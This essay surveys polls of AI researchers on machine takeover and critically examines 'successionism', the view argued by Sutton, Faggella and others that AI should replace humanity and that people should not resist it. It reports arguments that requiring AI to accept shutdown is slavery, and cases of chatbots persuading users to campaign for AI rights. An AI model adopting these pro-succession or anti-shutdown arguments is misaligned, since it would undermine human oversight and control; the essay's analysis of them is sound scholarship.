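In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. By calling a takeover a risk, Michie assumed it would be bad. Most people who have polled AI researchers since have done the same, so their results are much more informative about the dispute over how likely a takeover is than about the dispute over whether it would be bad.

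### AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at the second AGI conference, held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organisations. Seventeen of the 21 were actively working on AI.

The pollsters asked each participant to estimate the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a for-profit company. Four of the 21 put it above 60% for all three developers. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most participants thought the danger depended at least partly on who built the first such AGI. Several worried more about the AGI itself, while others worried more about the people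 controlling it.

It is hard to say what these participants feared. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the question as asking about a "strongly" negative outcome, but even that could mean extinction, a dictatorship or mass unemployment. One participant expected AGI to eliminate nearly all decently paid jobs, which the pollsters called disruptive "but not necessarily bad".

The respondents also gave their answers on paper and not anonymously, to a team that included the founder of the conference series. Nobody knows how many people declined to take part. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI unusually soon. That would affect their predicted dates more directly than their estimates of harm, though someone who expects AGI within 20 years has probably thought more about what it might do.

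In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled a more mixed audience at the Winter Intelligence conference, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. They collected 35 anonymous replies, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest were in other fields, from neuroscience to literature.

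Respondents divided their probability among five possible consequences of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, and put most of it at the two ends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the respondents did not simply divide into optimists and pessimists. One participant suggested that both could come true together, if great benefits came with an extraordinary need for control. People who expected an open-source project to succeed first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (a correlation of 0.64). That fits Goertzel's preference for open development, but it may only mean that optimistic people gave optimistic answers to both questions. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

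### The 2012 Oxford poll

Müller and Bostrom carried out a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups:

- participants in two AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012;
- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
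- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI because they thought it would associate the survey with one school of opinion. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the mean percentages.

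| Effect on humanity | AGI meetings | Philosophy of AI | Greek association | 100 most-cited | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28 | 17 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| On balance good | 25 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 28 |
| More or less neutral | 12 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| On balance bad | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Replies / people invited | 72 / 111 | 43 / 88 | 26 / 250 | 29 / 100 | 170 / 549 |

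(The AGI column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The AGI group gave catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did, but it also gave a higher probability to "extremely good". It put 52% on the two extremes combined, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, who favoured "on balance good".

Part of the gap probably comes from different expectations about superintelligence. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of matching them, while the median among the most-cited authors was 50%. If only such machines could cause a catastrophe, and they arrive within those 30 years or never, the AGI group's 24% becomes about 27% given superintelligence (24 ÷ 0.9), and the most-cited authors' 8% becomes 16% (8 ÷ 0.5). The ratio between the groups falls from 3 to about 1.7. This is rough,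 since it divides means by medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed less about how dangerous a superintelligence would be than about whether one would appear.

### Who attended and who answered

Müller and Bostrom classed the AGI group as "theoretical" when they compared the results, but they also wrote that the vast majority of its members did technical work, so the 24% comes mainly from technical people. They had just been at a meeting in Oxford where one of the two events was devoted to the impacts and risks of AGI. Müller and Bostrom had organised the risk event, and they sent out the questionnaire about ten days later under their own names, saying that Bostrom would use the results in his book on superintelligence. Only seven of the 111 participants had come for the risk event alone, but many of the others may have attended its talks.

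The AGI group's response rate, 65%, was the highest of the four. Even if all 39 members who didn't answer had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the mean for the whole group would still be 72 × 24 ÷ 111, or about 16%, so AGI researchers as a group did not treat catastrophe as negligible. The poll doesn't support the same conclusion about the 100 most-cited authors, because 71 of them didn't answer. If all 71 had said zero, the mean would fall from 8% to about 2%, and if they had been much more worried than those who did answer, it could be far higher than 8%.

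Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, had told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and they worried that other sceptics had stayed away too. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy and most-cited groups and pressed them by email, but got only three more replies. They then compared when these three expected human-level machines, but not how dangerous they thought the machines would be.

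Müller and Bostrom summarise the figures for all respondents as about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Those figures depend heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Without that group, the mean probability of catastrophe would fall from 18% to roughly 12%.

A mean also doesn't show how opinion is spread. Everyone in the AGI group could have answered 24%, or 17 people could have been certain of catastrophe while the other 55 thought it impossible, which gives almost the same mean. Less extremely, 54 people could have said 10% and 18 could have said 66%, in which case most members' estimates were well below the mean. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for the dates, and a minority with extreme views can't move a median much. For the effect on humanity, they reported only means.

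This may partly explain why Kruel's interviewees seemed more relaxed. Many of them were mainstream professors, closer to the most-cited authors than to the AGI group. He also asked about extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe.

### Where would a Cosmist put succession?

The survey's main flaw as a guide to AGI researchers' views on succession is the wording of the last option, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents who used it to predict an existential catastrophe also had to agree that the outcome would be extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom did not define "existential catastrophe" on the form. By Bostrom's own definition, the replacement of humanity by flourishing machines need not be an existential catastrophe, but many respondents would have understood the term to mean human extinction. The 2011 form had the same label.

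Suppose three respondents make the same forecast: a 40% chance that humans stay in charge and do very well, a 40% chance that machines with splendid lives replace humanity, and a 20% chance that worthless machines do. The first thinks any replacement is a disaster and enters 60% for catastrophe. The second is a Cosmist and enters 20% for catastrophe and 80% for "extremely good". The third is also a Cosmist, but might notice that the question was about the impact *on humanity*, decide that disappearing is bad for humanity however good it is for the universe, and enter 60% for catastrophe as well.

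The AGI group's 24% is therefore not an estimate of how likely machines are to replace people. Some of the 28% for "extremely good" may reflect futures without humans, and some of the 24% may come from people who thought the loss would be worth it. Nothing on the form would have distinguished de Garis, who dreaded extinction but sided with the Cosmists, from a Terran.

Respondents could add a short comment, and PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* reproduces about 70. David Davenport used his to give a view that the five options did not allow. He thought superior machines would likely replace humanity, unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that this was "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. No other comment welcomes replacement so plainly. This is weak evidence that the view was rare, because nobody had asked respondents about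 it and most wrote about timing or technical approaches.

Other comments show that "bad" could mean very different things. Bill Hibbard worried less about AI wiping humanity out than about it letting a small group dominate everyone else. Michael Bukatin thought that trying to control something much smarter than a human was not ethical, feasible or wise, and wanted people to work out a shared ethics with the AGI. Richard Sutton objected that the question assumed a single "impact on humanity", when different people have very different ideas of good and bad, and that it didn't say what respondents should compare the outcome with. Both complaints are fair. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself without AGI might call a future "good" that someone comparing it with a peaceful human civilisation would call terrible.

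### De Garis's vote

De Garis came closer to asking about values in the yes-or-no vote he usually held at the end of his talks. He asked whether his listeners personally felt that humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that the artilects might one day decide to wipe humanity out. The vote usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40.

If those audiences were even roughly typical, a large minority of people would accept some risk of extinction for the sake of godlike machines. But de Garis gives no dates, numbers of voters or descriptions of the audiences. The audiences had chosen to attend a talk about artilects and had just heard about an hour of argument from a man who found both sides compelling. The even split may partly reflect his balanced presentation.

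His question also doesn't specify the size of the risk. A listener who thought the chance of extermination was one in a million could vote yes while believing that extermination would be the worst thing possible. Another could vote yes because he thought artilects would be worth building even if they killed everybody. To tell these two apart, de Garis would have had to specify the probability, for instance by asking his audience to suppose that the artilects would certainly replace humanity. He had asked himself a question like that, but he doesn't report asking an audience.

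### Twelve futures to choose from

In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark surveyed the public about which future they would prefer, to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people. Tegmark asked them whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos, and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious.

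Respondents then chose among twelve scenarios, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In two of them, humanity disappears and AIs remain. In "Conquerors", AI decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them "a graceful exit", so that people regard the machines much as proud parents regard a child who outdoes them. This closely resembles Moravec's view. The academic pollsters had no way to record the difference between the two scenarios.

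A vote for "Descendants" would still need careful interpretation. In Conn's summary, the AIs make us *view* them as worthy, but they need not be worthy. A machine with no experiences could persuade people to admire it, and this might be easier for a persuasive machine than deserving the admiration. Everyone in the scenario is also content, which excludes the objection about consent that de Garis's Terrans raised. Somebody could choose it and still be horrified by any succession that people resisted.

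Counting favourites would also miss many people who accept succession. Goertzel might well have chosen "Libertarian Utopia", in which humans, transformed humans and superintelligent machines coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. That vote would not have shown how he ranked human survival against his other values. The list also includes a scenario similar to his AI Nanny, a "Gatekeeper" that prevents anyone from creating another superintelligence, though Goertzel wanted his version to be temporary. To find out who would accept replacement, Tegmark would have needed to ask people to rate each scenario, or to choose between "Descendants" and a decent human future.

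The survey is large but not representative. A random sample of 14,866 people would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but these respondents had come to the website of an organisation known for warning about AI, many presumably because they had read Tegmark's book or heard him interviewed. More respondents of the same kind would not correct for that. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) states that the survey had drawn more than 50,000 people by the end of the year.

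### Polls since 2025

The Future of Life Institute later commissioned a more conventional poll. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a national survey of 2,000 American adults from late September and early October 2025. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority opposed developing human-level systems until they were proven safe and controllable.

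The survey was about the conditions under which companies should build such systems, and people with opposite values could give the same answer. Yudkowsky, for instance, would want proof of safety partly for the sake of posthumans. The demand that systems be "controllable" is better evidence than the demand that they be "safe" that the public is reluctant to hand over the leading role, since a successor that humans could still control would not have succeeded them. But the survey combined the two words, so people who wanted safe machines but didn't care who was in charge couldn't say so separately.

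Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster, have much the same problem as the Oxford form. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. These similar figures may refer to different outcomes, since Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both expect machines to take control could honestly give very different figures, close to zero if they welcome it and close to 100% if they dread it.

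## Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella: the case for succession after 2014

When Richard Sutton answered the Oxford poll, he objected that different people have very different ideas of good and bad. He has since given his own view of a future in which machines succeed humanity. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He also works at Keen Technologies, a company trying to build AGI, so he is an AGI builder like de Garis and Goertzel.

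Sutton presented this view in "AI Succession", a 2023 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him as saying that people should not "fear succession" and "should not resist it". Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 340*, that Sutton expected machines to surpass humans and then replace them as the main force behind progress. Sutton thought humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it handled the transition carefully, and he did not predict that machines would kill anyone.

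### Is succession inevitable?

In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

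He concluded that succession, either to AIs or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel agreed with all four steps and with the conclusion.

The first step is true, but people can stop something without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence is a much harder case, because a country that gives it up may lose far more than countries lost by giving up a cheap refrigerant. Still, the first step shows only that a ban would be difficult, as de Garis's military argument did.

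The fourth step is doubtful for small differences in intelligence because, as Whitby observed, the cleverest people don't usually end up in charge. It is more plausible for a difference as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, which is presumably the kind Sutton has in mind.

But he can call the conclusion inevitable only if every step is almost certain. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance. For the conclusion to reach 99%, the steps would need to average about 99.75%.

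Sutton could answer that "inevitable" doesn't mean soon. If succession has a 1% chance of happening each year until it happens, it has a 63% chance of happening within a century and a more than 99.99% chance within a thousand years. This is probably the best way to read his claim, though it assumes that humanity neither dies out first nor finds a lasting way to prevent succession. But on this reading, the claim is no reason to build superintelligence now. People could accept that they will eventually have successors and still spend 200 years learning how to make good ones.

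The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it includes augmented humans. Sutton's prediction would come true if everyone chose to improve their own brains, or if machines took over and left nobody alive. He told Patel that the possibilities include "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". The four steps don't favour any of these outcomes.

### From inevitable to welcome

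In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests that AI is a stage the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can meet an inevitable illness with courage but would need some further reason to meet it with pride and a sense of adventure.

Another of Sutton's reasons is that understanding intelligence, which people have attempted for thousands of years, would be a great achievement. He is right, and it is a reason to be proud of the science. But someone could be proud of the science without welcoming succession, just as a physicist could be proud of understanding the atom without being glad about the bomb.

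Sutton also argues from what he calls "the point of view of the universe". He divides the universe's history into four great stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed beings. Plants and animals, including humans, are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. But a later stage isn't better just because it is later. The stars will eventually burn out, and that will be a later stage too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quotes Sutton as describing the development of superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", which would mean that nobody could call it good.

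The contrast between copying and designing also fits his own field badly. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a procedure for learning, and the machine learns the rest from experience. The engineers understand the procedure but may have little idea what the machine has learned. Parents are in much the same position with a child, and so was de Garis with the circuits he evolved.

Sutton thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to accept a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, trying hard to make them honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone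 could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that people manage to raise children anyway.

Sutton pointed out that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. He also said he was open to change because he thought the world was "pretty bad" as it was. Patel answered that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting it.

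Sutton then turned to the limits of human control. He said it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, and advised people to concentrate on their families and their own goals. This is a fair criticism of anyone with a detailed plan for the next million years, but somebody who builds a superintelligence is also deciding the future for everyone else, and much more forcefully than a person who asks the builder to wait.

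### AIs as citizens

Sutton made a better moral argument at a Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but thought some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. People with different goals usually live together without anyone forcing them to want the same things, and he expected that people and AIs could too. He warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as our successors.

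If a machine has feelings and wishes, it is probably wrong to own it. But this is an argument for giving such machines rights, and a society can free its slaves without handing them the government. It is also a reason not to create such machines until people are ready to treat them decently.

The comparison with human society holds only if nobody is strong enough to ignore everybody else. People with different goals compromise partly because each of them needs the others or could be hurt by them. Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent beings will gain the power, implies that this balance won't last. At the conference he said that he wanted to avoid dominance, but by his own account the machines will be able to dominate, though he can hope that they will choose not to.

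Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke with him, thought history was reassuring because it contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of wars of extermination, but it isn't true if the less smart beings include animals. The first settlers of New Zealand wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, within a few centuries by hunting it for food, without any hostility toward it.

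Rifat also lists points the speakers agreed on by the end, including that technological progress can look inevitable when it isn't, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If Sutton accepted this in 2023, it is hard to see why he was so sure of the four steps two years later.

### How dangerous Sutton thinks it is

Sutton disputes the likelihood of disaster as well as the value of what would be lost. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech that September in which he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that organisations and people who benefit from the fear were stoking it. According to galtay's summary of his keynote at a reinforcement learning conference that summer, he said that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world. So he is nearly certain that humans will lose the leading role and fairly confident that this will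 turn out well. Turing Post also quotes him as saying that having AIs as successors "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

Sutton's confidence about the outcome depends on what the successors are like, but he says little about how builders should ensure they turn out that way. Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values applies directly to this problem. Sutton's remark about who benefits from fear doesn't resolve it, since people who sell AI benefit when the public is unafraid.

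*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* calls Sutton a "collaborationist" and complains that he got a partnership with Keen when people should have shunned him. That is a proposal for how to treat him, and it doesn't address the four steps of his argument. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* has a more useful objection, which accepts his cosmic point of view for the sake of argument. If what matters is filling the universe with splendid minds, building them more slowly would lose at most a few galaxies a year, as they expand out of reach. If, as a rough guess, ten billion galaxies are within reach and three are lost each year, a century's delay would lose 300 of them, or three in every hundred million. Anyone who wants good minds to fill the cosmos should accept that delay if it raised the chance of getting them by even one in a million. An advocate of haste could still answer, as Goertzel did,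 that humanity may destroy itself during the delay, but that argument is about danger on Earth and gets no support from the size of the universe.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella founded Emerj, a market research firm that studies AI, but doesn't build AI himself. He writes about what should come after humanity and hosts interviews on the subject. He names de Garis as an early influence. He also spoke at a 2024 summit in Panama City whose lead organiser was Goertzel, according to Wood and Chace, who interviewed Faggella afterwards. Sutton was the second guest in Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series, in an episode that Faggella called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

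Faggella defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He says it would need consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to bring new kinds of experience and value into the world.

This improves on Sutton's case because it specifies when people should *not* hand over. A machine that felt nothing would fail the first test, however clever it was. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which replays its best experience forever, would fail the second. Someone who took both tests seriously would oppose most ways a company might rush to build AGI. Faggella does seem to think some successions would be bad. The outline of *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a recorded conversation with him, includes a part on scenarios to avoid.

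But the two traits leave out a lot. A conscious mind that never stopped developing could still be miserable or cruel, and might develop new kinds of misery. No one has a reliable way to check whether a machine is conscious, and the machine could tell people what they wanted to hear.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the fifteenth guest in the series, thinks of a worthy successor as a civilisation growing wiser, with AI as tools that help people think more clearly, according to Faggella's notes to the episode. On this reading, humanity could succeed itself without anyone needing to be replaced.

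### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. A Vox reporter who attended, and who had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy.

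In his talk, Faggella dismissed the wish to keep humanity in its present form as silly. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted humans to merge with AI, which would then control its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from one of the big AI companies went further and said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving. He reasoned that AI systems had learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

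The researcher's reason is weak. A family's letters may survive in an archive after everyone in the family has died, but few people would say that the family had survived. Whether the future was good would depend on what the machines did and felt, and having read our writing would not guarantee that they acted well or felt anything good.

Vox says that this view isn't fringe and is becoming highly influential. But the people in the room were there because Faggella had invited them, and they didn't all agree. Some were transhumanists who wanted a version of humanity to continue. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree. If that was even roughly true, the view is rare. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi posted on the EA Forum, the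 journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers, describes meeting a man who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running things after AGI. She didn't think this belief was common in the AI labs, but she thought it made safety policy harder to discuss.

### What happened to choice

Faggella's two traits correspond roughly to two of Goertzel's three values. Consciousness takes the place of joy, and autopoiesis is close to growth. Faggella has no counterpart to the third value, choice, which Goertzel had included largely to stop better minds from simply taking humans' places. Faggella might reply that a mind worthy of running the future would respect other people's choices, but he doesn't make this one of his tests, and he has mocked the hope of keeping humans permanently in charge as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

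Towards the end of the interview with Patel, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that succession is inevitable. People can volunteer for something inevitable, but those who decline will get it anyway. Even if everybody is free to refuse an implant, nobody can opt out of living in a world that machines run if humanity as a whole loses the leading role.

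Goertzel also wanted legacy humans to be able to stay as they were, though he named nobody who could enforce this. Sutton similarly promised humans a comfortable retirement, with even less to support the promise. He warned Patel against feeling that things should always go well for us because "we are here first". But people who ask to be left in peace on the land where they already live are making the same kind of claim. If humans aren't entitled to that peace, their retirement will depend on the machines' generosity. In asking whether humans are the best carriers of the flame, Faggella doesn't offer them even a retirement, and the biologist at his party expected most people to be left out.

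### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Vox traces the spread of these ideas among technologists to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Vox gives no source for the story. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was there, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017) as a long argument at a party in California, in which Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk has told the story several times, giving it as a reason he helped found OpenAI. He is an interested witness, since he was by then a competitor of Google's and later fell out with OpenAI. Page seems never to have given his own version in public.

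There is decent evidence that the argument took place and that Page used the word, but much less that he would have accepted human extinction. In Tegmark's account, Page also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That belief is partly a forecast, and Musk could have rejected it even if he cared nothing about species.

The accusation of prejudice is half right. Saying that a machine's pain doesn't count because the machine is made of silicon would be prejudice, but objecting to being replaced isn't. Someone can refuse to give up his house to a larger and happier family without thinking that the family matters less than he does.

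### Who else belongs on the list?

Vox counts effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as part of the same movement. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded it in 2022, is a builder in a loose sense, since he runs a company trying to build extremely efficient computers. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, and that people should help this process along. Even if the physics is right, a process the universe favours shouldn't need much help, and, as a forest fire shows, something can capture and release energy very quickly without being better than what it replaces.

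The other people Vox names are less convincing examples. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc writers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote in his manifesto that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of succession. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed. People can want to build AI as fast as possible because they expect to stay in charge of it.

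### Kulveit: why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls the view "successionism" and tries to explain its appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Kulveit's premise is that ideas spread when they benefit the people who hold them, whether or not they are true. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic argument that it could be disastrous but keep working on it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to think that machines will make one's talents obsolete, the thought of extinction is dreadful, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes all of these discomforts, because builders can then see themselves as heroes and regard what humanity loses as progress.

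Kulveit thinks people assemble the belief from existing ideas: that humans are cruel and stupid, that favouring one's own species is like racism, that AIs are our children, and that nobody can stop progress. Sutton's remark that "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled" is an example of the idea that AIs are our children. Kulveit illustrates the claim of inevitability by quoting Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded a company to automate work and wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. A person could believe that without wanting machines to replace humanity.

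Several readers objected. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and pointed out that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. Another reader gave the example of the economist Tyler Cowen, who has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they have a momentous secret. A third wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might itself be comfortable, since someone who expects to fail can't be blamed for failing. The same appeal to discomfort could be used to explain away any belief.

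Kulveit accepted that the essay should have used more than one ideology as an example, but held that successionism needs a special explanation. He argued that it is unlikely to spread because it is true, since it doesn't help anyone predict or build things and hardly any philosophers endorse it. But this assumes that the view is badly argued, which was the point Ngo wanted settled first.

The theory also doesn't fit some of the people in this history well. De Garis believed in the greatness of his artilects but still had nightmares about them. Faggella had no AI-building career to justify. Kulveit allows that most builders deal with the tension in other ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better if good people get there first. Discomfort might then explain why builders want *some* justification, but not why a few of them choose successionism. The theory could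 be tested, because if Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among people who work on AGI than among equally well-informed people who don't.

The essay's appendix argues against the view directly and is more persuasive. Kulveit suggests that a wiser humanity might one day decide to hand over to machines, and that this would be very different from a handover by people in a race. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might be good, then acting as if the succession we are likely to get would be good. This fits Sutton, who concedes that there are bad outcomes but tells people not to resist. Kulveit also notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights, though nobody thinks those versions should run the world. A machine may therefore convince people that it is a worthy successor long before it is one.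 Finally, most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to use force or trickery, or change people's minds.

### Builders who want to keep control

By late 2026 some of the most powerful builders were taking the opposite position from Sutton. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above capability, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). The code requires a model to accept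 being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

These statements bear on Sutton's first and third steps. If a handful of companies can agree to stop at a certain level, humanity doesn't need a single government or a shared view of how to run the world. So far this is only a proposal, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft to train anything. Companies also have an interest in telling customers and governments that people will stay in charge. The researcher who was cheerful about extinction spoke to Vox on condition of anonymity, so public statements may make builders look more united than they are.

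Sutton would probably object to the Microsoft code. It requires a model to accept being switched off and never put its own aims first, which makes the model what he calls a slave, if it is a being at all. Microsoft can avoid the charge only if its models cannot be wronged, or if it is willing to stop before building one that can. Altman and Brockman have said they would forgo superintelligence rather than lose control. It will become clear whether they mean it only if they have to stop while a competitor continues.
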